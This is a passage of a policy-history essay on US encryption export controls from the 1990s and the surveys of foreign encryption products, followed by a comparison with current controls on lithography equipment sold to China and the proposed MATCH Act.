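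TIS had expanded its list to 656 foreign products by December 1997. George Washington University's Cyberspace Policy Institute then updated it with NAI Labs, which had been TIS's research division until another company bought TIS. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against encryption controls, paid part of the cost. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) describes how the researchers sent a questionnaire to newsgroups and mailing lists, went through buyers' guides and magazines, and found most of the new products with web search engines. In three weeks they added 149 products, for a total of 805. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104, then Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel.

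The total may be too high. The 149 additions account for the whole increase since 1997, which suggests that the researchers removed few or no products that had left the market. They called the additions "new to market", but some may only have been new to the survey. Five came from a Mexican company founded in 1996.

At least 167 of the foreign products used algorithms stronger than DES. Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three keys, appeared in at least 123 products, and IDEA, a 128-bit algorithm from Switzerland, in at least 54. Many products offered more than one algorithm. By 1999 DES was no longer good protection for valuable secrets, because in July 1998 a custom-built machine costing about $210,000 had found a DES key in 56 hours. Someone who wanted encryption that a government could not break therefore had only about a fifth of the catalogue to choose from, though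 that was still a lot of choice.

### The government's own study

In late 1994, National Security Advisor Anthony Lake ordered the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) to study the international market for encryption software. They finished the study in July 1995 and published a declassified version in January 1996. The NSA had a stake in the findings because its work includes intercepting and reading foreign communications.

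Commerce studied the market while the NSA examined the products. Under Secretary of Commerce Reinsch (1996) described the methods to a Senate committee in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. Commercial officers in 31 US embassies reported on local demand and the American share of sales. Commerce also polled security specialists at ten large American companies and mailed a questionnaire to about 200 firms that it believed were in the encryption business. Only 36 firms answered the questionnaire, which Reinsch called disappointing. He concluded that many firms could not or would not quantify their losses.

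The NSA ran the most serious test of quality in any of these studies. The government bought 28 foreign software products, and NSA cryptanalysts (specialists in breaking codes) examined them. Some were less secure than their makers advertised, according to the Commerce press release reproduced in *PRD/NSC 48*, an archive entry from the Federation of American Scientists. The press release added that customers could not tell how strong a product really was, so they sometimes bought a weak foreign product because it was labeled as stronger than an American one.

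"Some" could mean three products or twenty. The government blacked out the NSA's analysis in the public version, which Wolfe (1998) complained about in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. Readers could learn that 21 of the 28 products were said to use DES and seven used proprietary systems, but not which ones had failed or why. This was the same problem as with the wafer saws in the 1980s. The public could not check the government's test, even though it was the better one. The industry's list was easy to check but contained very little testing.

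At a meeting of a federal advisory board in July 1993, an administration representative had already said that the government needed to know how foreign products affected the market, not just that they existed. Walker replied that in similar cases the Commerce Department asked only whether foreign products existed, not what share of the market they had. He added that however much information the industry supplied, the administration would ask for more.

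Walker was right that market share is not one of the criteria in Commerce's foreign availability rules, but those rules have never treated a product's existence as sufficient. The officials' question also made sense if the aim was to keep foreign messages readable, because even many excellent products would not have made much difference to the NSA if hardly anyone used them.

### Why quality was the disputed point

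The National Research Council committee, which included people from law, intelligence and computer science, did its own review of some products in the TIS catalogue, using only brochures and manuals. TIS had literature for more than 800 American and foreign products, but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves.

Some serious mistakes were clear from the manuals alone. A Danish program used eight typed characters as its DES key. The committee expected many customers to type only letters, all in the same case, which allows 26 to the eighth power, or about 209 billion, different keys. A full 56-bit key has about 345,000 times as many possibilities. Although the program used DES, it could give a careless customer less protection than the 40-bit software that American companies were already free to export.

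Other products had similar problems. One from New Zealand accepted a key of a single character. The maker of an Israeli product supplied a "super-password" with it. A British manual recommended that a whole organisation share one master key, so a single leak would expose everyone's files. These faults were in how the products created and handled keys, not in the algorithm, so a buyer comparing labels would be unlikely to notice them.

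A program can use a good algorithm and still be insecure. The State Department checked 40-bit software that qualified for easier export by sending the company a sample message and a key, and the company's program had to return the correct encrypted text. A similar check on a DES program would show that it performed DES correctly, but the program could pass and still let its owner choose an easily guessed key, such as the letter A.

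The committee had no reason to believe that American companies' stand-alone security products were more secure on average than foreign ones. It cited a magazine reviewer who was not a cryptographer but opened protected files from four of eight popular US programs in less than two hours. Hoffman and colleagues also judged foreign and American quality to be comparable on average. NAI Labs had bought or downloaded a number of foreign products, which gives that judgement some weight, but their report contains no test results. Walker had called the six programs from 1993 first-rate implementations of DES, but he described no test, and the Russian program used a different algorithm. The Commerce Department still maintained in its annual report of March 1998 that American encryption was superior "on the whole", but Wolfe pointed out that nobody outside the government could examine the basis for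 this.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Under the legal test, a foreign product and an American one are still comparable if both have serious security flaws. An intelligence agency cares whether it can still read the messages, so for its purposes a badly designed foreign program does not defeat a control just because the American program is equally bad. On the available evidence, the survey made the better case on comparability, but it did not show that a typical product in its catalogue would stop the NSA from reading messages.

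The quality of the typical foreign product may not have mattered, because a careful buyer could look for a good one. Wolfe relied on this when he wrote about algorithms instead of product counts. Cryptographers around the world had studied IDEA and thought highly of it, its source code was available on the Internet, and no country had a monopoly on the mathematics. This is a strong argument about what an expert could obtain, but a weaker one about an ordinary business that could not tell a sound program from a poor one.

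### Encryption inside other programs

Ordinary businesses mostly wanted encryption inside the software they already used, and the catalogue was much weaker in this category. The Commerce–NSA study found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. American companies made nearly all the word processors, databases and similar programs that had it, and most used keys of 40 bits or less so that they could export the programs easily. Reinsch told the Senate committee that customers chose a spreadsheet for how well it worked as a spreadsheet, so weak encryption had lost these companies few sales so far.

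American companies that sold stand-alone security programs faced real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel. They could not simply sell a weaker version, because customers bought these programs for their security. A long list of foreign stand-alone programs was therefore good evidence of competition in this part of the industry, but poor evidence that a foreign company could replace Microsoft Word.

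The National Research Council committee thought this difference helped the government's case. Separate encryption programs are a nuisance, so people use them less often, and they threaten intelligence gathering less than encryption built into everyday software does. The committee concluded that export controls had slowed the spread of encryption around the world somewhat. It could not say how much, because few people used encryption even in the United States, where they could buy any encryption product they wanted. It also acknowledged that the major powers had their own systems, which American controls could not affect.

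Wolfe replied that most strong foreign products worked well under Windows and that people who wanted better protection would take the trouble to install them. Terrorists and foreign governments might well do so, but I doubt a busy sales department would. Much of what the NSA intercepted was unencrypted traffic from people who had not tried to protect it.

Buyers also had to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar supplier. The committee doubted that large companies would depend on free programs from the Internet, which came with little support and might contain code that nobody had checked. It also noted that opponents of strong encryption could anonymously release programs with back doors. Hoffman and colleagues partly answered this objection by describing nine established foreign competitors. Data Fellows of Finland, for example, listed NASA and the US Air Force among its customers. But the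 list came from the company itself and did not show which customers had bought encryption rather than the antivirus software it also sold.

### Copying a program and building a machine

The surveys included little information about quantity, which hardly mattered for software that anyone could copy. Technical support and training are harder to replicate, but someone who only wants to hide a message can often do without them.

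This applies only to the software in the catalogue. Many of the early products were hardware or needed special hardware, and the National Research Council committee thought governments could control those much like traditional munitions. A company that makes encryption boxes has to buy parts and assemble each box. In 1993 hardware still had the larger share of the foreign market, although the market was moving towards software.

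A few developers can produce a good encryption program quickly, as happened with the Netscape web browser in 1998. Netscape's export version had 40-bit encryption. On March 31 the company published the browser's source code with the encryption routines taken out, so that export controls did not apply. Nine developers in Australia and three in Britain immediately began putting full-strength encryption back in. According to Wolfe, they had a Linux version ready 15 hours later, and Windows versions soon followed. The new browser used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values as 40-bit keys.

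If one person has a copy of this browser, and everyone with a copy passes on one more each day, there will be more than a million equally good copies after 20 days. The American control can still inconvenience people who have not heard of the foreign version, but it cannot keep 128-bit encryption from anyone who looks for it. More foreign browsers would change very little.

Suppose instead that a foreign company builds one lithography machine as good as the controlled kind. To use invented figures, the machine can process 3,000 wafers a day and the target country's factories need to process 300,000, so it covers 1% of the need. The company must build 99 more to cover the rest, each with its own lenses, light source and moving stages. At five a year, this takes almost 20 years, and any of the later machines could turn out worse than the first. The control therefore remains effective against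 most of the country's chip production for a long time, even though an equally good foreign substitute exists.

The browser would also have been awkward to judge under the legal test because its encryption was foreign but most of its other code was American. A fully foreign substitute was possible too, since the algorithms and the Internet's technical standards were public. TIS itself hired British scientists to rewrite its e-mail program from the same published specification, using versions of the algorithms already available in Britain. By contrast, a lithography company can publish a complete description of its machine without giving anyone the factory, suppliers and experience needed to make one.

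### Counting again in 2016

The last big survey came out of a different argument, in which American and British officials wanted companies to build in backdoors that would let the police read encrypted messages. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, set out to learn whether people could avoid a backdoor law by switching to foreign products. Grauer (2016), in *Strong Crypto Is Widely Available Outside The US*, reported for Forbes that Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer and critic of backdoors, did the work as part of a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Center.

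Schneier asked for suggestions on his blog and in his newsletter, which together had more than 250,000 readers, and then published a draft for them to correct. He learned of about 600 products this way. The researchers found the rest by searching Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. They took most of their information from the products' own websites and did not test the products. They wrote that foreign products seemed no better or worse than American ones, "based on the marketing materials we read".

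The researchers counted 865 products from 55 countries. The United States had 304, other countries had 546 (63% of the total), and the researchers could not identify the country of origin for the remaining 15. Among the other countries, Germany had the most, with 112, followed by Britain, Canada, France and Sweden. *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016), which announced the results, gave a slightly higher count of 567 foreign products.

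The definition of a product was broad, and the list included complete e-mail services, password managers, routers and tools for programmers. Algeria's only entry was a free piece of code for Arduino, a small circuit board popular with hobbyists. Some products were also hard to assign to one country, because international teams wrote many of the free programs and companies could move. The secure-communications firm Silent Circle, for example, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014.

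These totals are a poor measure of how available encryption was. Schneier and colleagues counted 546 foreign products in 2016, about a third fewer than the 805 counted in 1999, and very few of the earlier products were still on the list. Yet encryption had become much easier to get. In 1999 customers had to order many products by mail, while in 2016 they could download almost any of them in minutes.

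A count also doesn't measure how many people use each product or how much business American companies lose to it. A committee of outside advisers to the Commerce Department thought the controls were doing real damage to American industry, but in a September 1998 report, which Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, it warned that "simply counting" foreign products did not accurately measure the controls' effect. The committee said that one good product in a growing market, such as Internet banking, could harm American sellers more than dozens of obscure ones.

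The number of countries is more informative because it shows how many governments the United States would have had to persuade to cut off the supply. By 1999, at least 67 countries had makers or distributors of encryption products, and 35 had makers. An agreement among the largest producers would have left many other suppliers, and free software was even harder to stop. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a popular disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania developed their own versions.

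## What the surveys contributed to the end of encryption controls

Between 1998 and 2000 the Clinton administration dropped most of its licence requirements for commercial encryption. In 1996, two years before the first broad relaxation, President Clinton had excused officials from applying the foreign availability test to encryption. That decision is hard to reconcile with the common account that the government gave in because industry surveys proved strong encryption was on sale all over the world.

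### The order that set the test aside

As long as the State Department licensed encryption as a munition, it could ignore foreign availability. The National Research Council pointed out, however, that for goods on the Commerce Department's list, the law required officials to consider whether foreign companies offered an equivalent. Moving encryption to that list would therefore have given the industry's catalogue a legal use it had never had.

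Clinton ordered the transfer of encryption products on November 15, 1996. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), issued the same day and usually known as Executive Order 13026, made the foreign availability provisions of the Export Administration Act, and the regulations based on them, inapplicable to those products. Clinton did this because he had determined that exports could harm the United States "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that officials could not disclose the facts about foreign availability, or let a court review them, without revealing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products when deciding on a licence, but did not have to act on what he found.

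Clinton's order went much further than a national security override, because it required no finding of foreign availability and no negotiations with the supplying countries, and it had no expiry date.

The claim about secrecy was plausible. To prove that a foreign program was a poor substitute, the NSA might have had to reveal that it could break the program, and the maker could then have fixed the flaw. But the order kept the evidence secret regardless of how strong it was.

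### The government's case for keeping the controls

The government made its fullest public argument in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, which Justice Department lawyers wrote after November 1997 for a lawsuit over encryption software. They accepted that other countries had encryption and that the NSA dealt with it every day, but argued that the agency's work would become even harder if anyone abroad could get good American products in any quantity. They said that some potential users had no Internet access and that others might distrust free programs from unknown sources. They added that the existence of a foreign product did not show how many people used it or how well it worked.

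This is a good argument for a control that is meant to slow the spread of encryption. The National Research Council committee thought the controls had two main purposes, to delay that spread and to give the government a way to monitor and influence commercial products. A control can do both even if a determined buyer has alternatives. But the same argument would justify the control however many foreign products there were, so it offers no basis for deciding when to end the control. The lawyers defending the rules also needed to show only a rational basis for them, which the government could do without producing evidence.

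The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), as BIS was then called, offered a more factual defence in its 1999 foreign policy report. In the chapter *Encryption*, the bureau wrote that claims about wide foreign availability and large losses "do not appear to be entirely accurate". It cited the survey's count of 656 foreign products, but argued that product quality and other countries' export controls also mattered, and that American companies dominated the market.

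They then admitted that few if any customers checked the quality of a product's encryption before buying, and that some foreign companies used the American controls as a selling point. Both admissions hurt their case. If buyers went by price, features and advertised strength, an American company that had to advertise a shorter key would gain little from better cryptography.

Two years later, the Bureau of Export Administration made a better argument in its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). It acknowledged that more countries could now make sophisticated encryption, but said that most of them shared American security concerns and that a "core group" of leading companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. It concluded that controls could therefore be very effective, and repeated the argument in its *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002).

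The strongest answer to a survey that counts products is that hundreds of small suppliers matter much less if most customers buy from a few large companies whose governments cooperate. That cooperation had a large gap until December 1998, because the Wassenaar Arrangement let its members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. The members then agreed to a 64-bit limit. By 2001 the United States had also stopped requiring licences for most commercial sales, so the officials were defending far fewer controls than the industry had attacked.

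### What the courts did with foreign availability

In 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier, who led the 2016 survey. The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction but ruled that a diskette containing source code from the book was a munition. Karn sued, arguing among other things that the algorithms on the diskette were already widely available in other countries.

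Judge Charles Richey ruled against Karn in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996). Richey reasoned that the President had decided the spread of cryptographic products would harm the country, and that this judgment stood even though people could get such software through the Internet. He wrote that Karn simply disagreed with the President's foreign policy and was presenting this as a dispute about facts. Richey said the court would not look into the dispute even if it were factual, so it never weighed Karn's evidence of foreign availability.

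The transfer to Commerce gave Karn a second chance, because the law behind the Commerce rules did not expressly bar judicial review, as the munitions law had. An appeals court sent the case back in January 1997. Karn then asked Commerce to lift the controls on the diskette, again pointing out that the code was on the Internet. Under Secretary Reinsch refused that November. He repeated the President's determination on foreign availability, although Clinton's order had left Commerce free to consider the question.

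The district court later ordered a hearing, but only on whether the diskette and the printed code differed materially as a means of producing a working encryption system. Karn had supplied some evidence himself by scanning the book's Triple DES code into a computer. According to the U.S. Department of State brief, he had to stop and correct errors five times before the code worked. The scanner had introduced some of the errors, and others were in the book. An expert could clearly use the printed version, but for anyone else it was a poor substitute for the diskette.

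Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, did better with an argument about free speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the Commerce rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The rules set no deadline once an application had gone to the President, allowed no judicial review, and placed no real limits on officials' discretion. Patel did not base the decision on foreign availability.

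Patel came closest to discussing foreign availability when she criticised the exemption for printed code. The government's lawyers had conceded that, with the exemption in place, the controls made encryption harder to get only for less skilled people. Patel replied that those who posed a greater threat would probably make the effort to use the printed code. Her reasoning was the same as in a foreign availability claim, except that the substitute was an American book.

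According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, updated in January 2001, a panel of appeals judges upheld Patel's decision by two to one in May 1999. The full court agreed in September to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000 it sent the case back to the panel because Commerce had just changed its rules, and in February the department reportedly told Bernstein he could post his code online. The case may have put pressure on the government, but no final judgment had forced it to change the rules.

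A third case might have made foreign availability matter in court. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In April 2000 another appeals court held that source code was protected speech. It added that the government might have to prove that its rules would reduce real harms "in a direct and material way". A judge applying that standard would have found it hard to ignore foreign programs that did the same thing as Junger's. But the decision came three months after the administration had relaxed the controls.

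### The 1996 committee and the cost of lost sales

The National Research Council committee could weigh the evidence that Richey refused to consider, and Trusted Information Systems briefed it twice on the industry survey. The committee found many weak products and thought the controls had slowed the spread of encryption somewhat. It still recommended that policy should "promote and encourage the widespread use of cryptography" while respecting the needs of police and intelligence agencies. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reported that the committee also called for looser export controls.

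Some of the committee's reasons concerned foreign products that did not exist yet. The committee noticed that officials judged foreign competition by what was available on the day of a decision, while companies worried about what might be available later. The difference mattered because an organisation that has built its work around one company's software finds it expensive to switch. By the time a comparable foreign product met the legal test, its maker might already have won customers that American companies could not get back.

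The committee also thought that tight controls could eventually hurt intelligence gathering. American companies had to let the government examine their products closely to get export approval. If customers moved to foreign suppliers, the government would know less about the encryption they were using and have less influence over it.

Another of its arguments, which did not depend on foreign products, was that the export limit also weakened the software Americans used at home, because companies preferred to sell one version everywhere. Microsoft, for example, shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had broken a 40-bit message in eight days with a single $83,000 computer.

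The industry's estimates of its losses were less useful. The committee collected figures from three trade groups: the Software Publishers Association, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project.

| Trade group | Estimate | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993, from a survey by the National Computer Security Association |
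| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" in 1993 because companies could not sell software with strong encryption worldwide |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion | Possible yearly revenue exposure on encryption products in 2000 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion | Possible yearly revenue exposure on associated computer systems in 2000 |

The highest figure is 375 times the lowest, mainly because the groups counted different things. If a foreign bank rejects a $1 million computer system because its encryption is too weak, a group could count the loss as $1 million or as just the value of the encryption. Revenue "at risk" also includes sales that a company may still make.

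It was not even clear when a sale counted as lost. An American company might decline to bid because it expected to be refused a licence, or it might bid with 40-bit encryption and be rejected. A foreign customer might never invite it to bid, perhaps because of the controls or its prices. The National Research Council committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It still considered the lower end, a few hundred million dollars a year, significant and likely to grow.

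Government figures had the opposite bias, making the controls look almost harmless. In fiscal 1998, according to the Bureau of Export Administration, Commerce approved 1,575 encryption applications worth about $2 billion and denied only 13, worth about $2 million. But companies had told the committee that they often did not apply, because officials had warned them in preliminary talks that their applications would fail. Neither set of numbers can show how much business went to the foreign companies in the survey.

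### Bills that would have brought the test back

The survey would have mattered most under the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, which Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced in February 1999. The bill would have required Commerce, after a 15-day technical review, to allow exports of strong encryption for non-military uses if a foreign supplier was selling something comparable without effective restrictions. The bill did not require foreign products to be available in sufficient quantity, so one comparable product could have been enough. An exporter would have had a fair chance of finding one among the 805 products in the survey. Commerce could still have blocked a sale if it had substantial evidence that a particular buyer wanted the product for military or terrorist purposes.

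The bill eventually had 258 co-sponsors, well over half the House. Five committees approved versions of it, but the Armed Services and Intelligence committees' versions would have allowed strict controls to continue. A Senate committee approved a separate bill, sponsored by John McCain, that would also have relaxed the controls. The administration opposed both bills, and neither went any further, according to the Congressional Research Service. The previous Congress had also considered several encryption bills, but neither chamber voted on any of them.

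Congress therefore never restored the test that Clinton had set aside. The bills may have influenced the administration, which announced its largest concession in September 1999, two months after the last of the House committees reported. An administration facing a bill with majority support has good reason to offer some of what the bill's supporters want. This is an inference from the timing, and officials did not cite the bills as a reason.

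### What the administration gave up

The administration had first tried to get companies to adopt key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain, by offering them easier exports. Under a policy announced in October 1996, companies could export products with key recovery at any key length after one review. For two years, they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan to develop products that had it.

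In September 1998 Vice President Gore dropped the requirement that companies submit a key-recovery plan before exporting 56-bit encryption. By then 56-bit encryption offered little protection against a well-funded attacker, because a machine had broken DES that July. The administration also let companies export stronger encryption to more kinds of customers, including insurers, health organisations and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms.

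The announcement of September 1999 was much more important. Companies would be able to sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers after a technical review, except in the seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Commerce expanded the plan after companies and privacy groups criticised it, and published the rules on January 14, 2000. That October it ended the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

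Licence applications fell from 1,753 in fiscal 1998 to 1,094 in 2000 and 341 in 2001. The value of approved applications dropped from about $1.9 billion in 2000 to $31.1 million in 2001, because most products no longer needed a licence. The government still reviewed most products before export, required reports on some sales, and controlled sales of more specialised products to many foreign governments.

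### Why the administration relaxed the controls

The best-documented cause is allied policy, although it explains only the last step. The Bureau of Export Administration said it changed the rules in October 2000 to coordinate them with new European Union regulations. Presumably it did not want European companies to be able to sell more easily to the same customers. That is a concern about foreign competition, but it came from what European governments allowed rather than from a list of products.

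The failure of key recovery probably explains much of the 1998 decision. The two-year period for 56-bit exports was due to end on January 1, 1999, so the administration had to choose between ending those exports and letting them continue without the promised recovery systems. The surveys are more relevant to key recovery than to the aim of slowing the spread of encryption. A customer who did not want a third party to hold a spare key could buy a foreign product without one, so key recovery could not work worldwide unless other governments joined in.

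The Internet made the controls harder to enforce. Officials acknowledged that they had trouble detecting some exports because people could send software online, and that open-source programs were harder to control than proprietary ones. The Internet also created demand for strong encryption from online shops and banks. Both the enforcement problems and the demand existed when Clinton signed the 1996 order, but they grew with electronic commerce.

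The effects of litigation and lobbying are hard to separate. The government lost the Bernstein appeal four months before the September 1999 announcement, and Commerce's revised plan made source code easier to export, which was what Bernstein and Karn had sued over. Officials gave more credit to their talks with industry, which began in March 1998. The groups they consulted included Americans for Computer Privacy, which had helped pay for the 1999 survey. So officials heard from at least one of the survey's sponsors, though this does not show that the survey persuaded anyone.

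The timing suggests that the counts of foreign encryption products had little effect by themselves. The industry had been presenting them since October 1993, and officials were still defending the controls in early 1999. The June 1999 update came three months before the government announced that it would relax the controls, but it mostly added products to a list officials already knew about.

The surveys made it hard to deny that foreign encryption existed. Officials used the industry's count in their own report, and the debate shifted to quality, market share and allies' controls. Companies and their supporters in Congress no longer had to prove that foreign encryption existed, which helped their case but fell far short of defeating the controls.

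The official reports also changed after the relaxation. In 1999 the section on foreign availability was mostly a rebuttal of the industry's claims. In 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the rebuttal and wrote that the United States recognised "the continued development of foreign-made encryption hardware and software". It described the new policy as a response to the international market that would help American companies keep their lead. This passage is the closest officials came to saying that foreign products had persuaded them to relax the controls, but they wrote it after the decision, when it was a convenient explanation. Directly below the passage, they reprinted Clinton's 1996 determination that foreign availability did not require them to lift the controls.

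## Lithography and other chipmaking tools: who can supply China

In 2024 only two companies sold immersion DUV lithography machines: ASML of the Netherlands, with 98.7% of the market, and Nikon of Japan, with 1.3%. Only ASML sold EUV machines. The market shares appear in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its forecasts about AI. By comparison, companies in at least 35 countries were making encryption products by 1999.

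Lithography is an unusual subject for a foreign availability claim because no American company makes either kind of machine. Usually, an American exporter complains that a foreign rival is taking its sales. The best lithography machines are foreign, and the United States restricts their sale through controls on the American parts they contain and through agreements with the Dutch and Japanese governments. If those governments block sales, China has to rely on the machines it already owns and whatever its own companies can build.

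### How light limits the size of features

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

feature size = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Feature size here means half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern of parallel lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but a film of water under the lens lets immersion machines reach 1.35. The factor k1 depends on things chipmakers can improve themselves, such as the mask that carries the pattern, the angle of the light, and the photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on the wafer). In a single exposure of evenly spaced lines, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, and factories usually stay a little above that.

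| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature size at k1 = 0.30 | Feature size at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |

EUV's aperture is only a quarter as large, but its wavelength is a fourteenth as long, so it prints features about 3.5 times finer.

Names such as "28 nm" and "7 nm" are labels for generations of chips, not measurements of anything on them. The densest lines on a typical 28 nm chip have a feature size of about 45 nm, which an immersion machine can print in one exposure. On a 7 nm chip, the feature size is about 20 nm, which is far too small to print in one exposure.

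Chipmakers can still make 7 nm chips on immersion machines by multipatterning, which builds up one layer from several exposures. They can put every second line on one mask and the remaining lines on another. Each mask then has a feature size of 40 nm, which the machine can print, and the second exposure fills the gaps left by the first. Other versions print a coarse pattern once and use extra deposition and etching steps to multiply the lines. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used this approach to make advanced chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made with DUV on its newest process.

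The extra exposures take time, so a factory needs more machines for the same output. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives the speed of ASML's best immersion machines as 330 wafers an hour. Such a machine finishes at most 165 wafers an hour if a layer needs two exposures, and about 82 if it needs four.

Multipatterning also lowers yield, because each exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. The alignment error is called overlay. In a hypothetical process that adds 30 steps, each of which ruins 1% of the chips, only about 74% of the chips would survive the added steps. Yields are lower for large chips, because each has more area where a defect can fall, and TechInsights expects low yields if SMIC uses its newest process for data-centre AI chips.

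### The parts that few companies can make

ASML buys from about 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. All but a few of these suppliers have competitors. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company 24.9% owned by ASML, makes the optics. Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013, makes light sources, and Trumpf of Germany makes the lasers that drive the EUV source. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else, according to the AI Futures Project.

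China also depends on imports for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the resist that the country's factories use for the two main kinds of DUV light. A chipmaker with a perfect Chinese lithography machine would still have to import resist, mostly from Japan.

Unlike a team writing encryption software, a lithography company needs lenses, a light source, moving stages and software that all meet the specification, because a weakness in any one of them limits the whole machine.

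### What ASML can still sell

A machine that China can buy from the Netherlands counts as available-in-fact, but the United States can ask the Dutch government to stop the sale, and has done so several times. In 2019 it pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and none has gone there since. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including some lithography, etching and deposition tools. The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September, and extended the requirement to two older models a year later.

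These measures leave a gap because exporters can still sell to China with a licence. The AI Futures Project found that Chinese companies could still get the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine from 2015 that can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls on China, complains in its October 2025 report *Selling the Forges of the Future* that allied rules keep advanced DUV equipment from particular Chinese chipmakers but allow sales to the rest of the country. Under these rules, a factory without a restricted owner can buy a machine that SMIC's advanced factories cannot.

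ASML has had a strong reason to keep selling to China, which accounted for 41% of its system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025. China's share then dropped to roughly 16% of net sales in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress want to close the gap by law. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, reached the House on April 2 with sponsors from both parties. It would give allied countries that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American controls. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally taking verifiable steps toward matching them. If the ally still missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American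 controls directly to its exports.

The department's main tool for this would be the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or components. Under the bill, any American content would be enough, and ASML's machines contain plenty of it.

If talks with the supplying country fail, the MATCH Act would lead the United States to extend its control to the foreign supplier, whereas Part 768 requires BIS to eventually drop the control.

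The bill covers both sales and servicing, which it defines to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. It would require the government to refuse licences for servicing at covered factories, including those of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The servicing limits could matter more than the sales ban, because Chinese factories depend on ASML machines that are already installed and would gradually become less reliable under a servicing ban. Tom's Hardware reported that some factories are preparing for this with independent engineers and grey-market spare parts.

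The bill also has its own foreign availability test. It covers a tool if officials determine that no "country of concern" makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. This test is much harder for a Chinese product to pass than the one in Part 768, because the product must be comparable to the world's best machine, which for lithography is ASML's, and "high volume" is not limited to military needs. The bill also fixes the comparison at the date of enactment, so a Chinese machine that caught up later would arguably not count.

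Even this test is irrelevant for immersion lithography, because the bill covers all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Congress would decide the question in advance, as Clinton did for encryption in 1996, but without claiming, as he did, that the evidence was secret.

According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 36 votes to 8 on April 22, so the final terms may differ from the original. By November, congressional negotiators were discussing whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

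On November 26 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He objected in particular to American rules that apply to Dutch exports, and said that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it. Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report from Chinese state media, quotes him as saying that the main priority was to get the bill out of the defence package. On November 27, ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion urging the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions.

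JPMorgan estimated that the controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gave a figure of up to $9 billion for the sales at risk, about the size of ASML's whole business in China.

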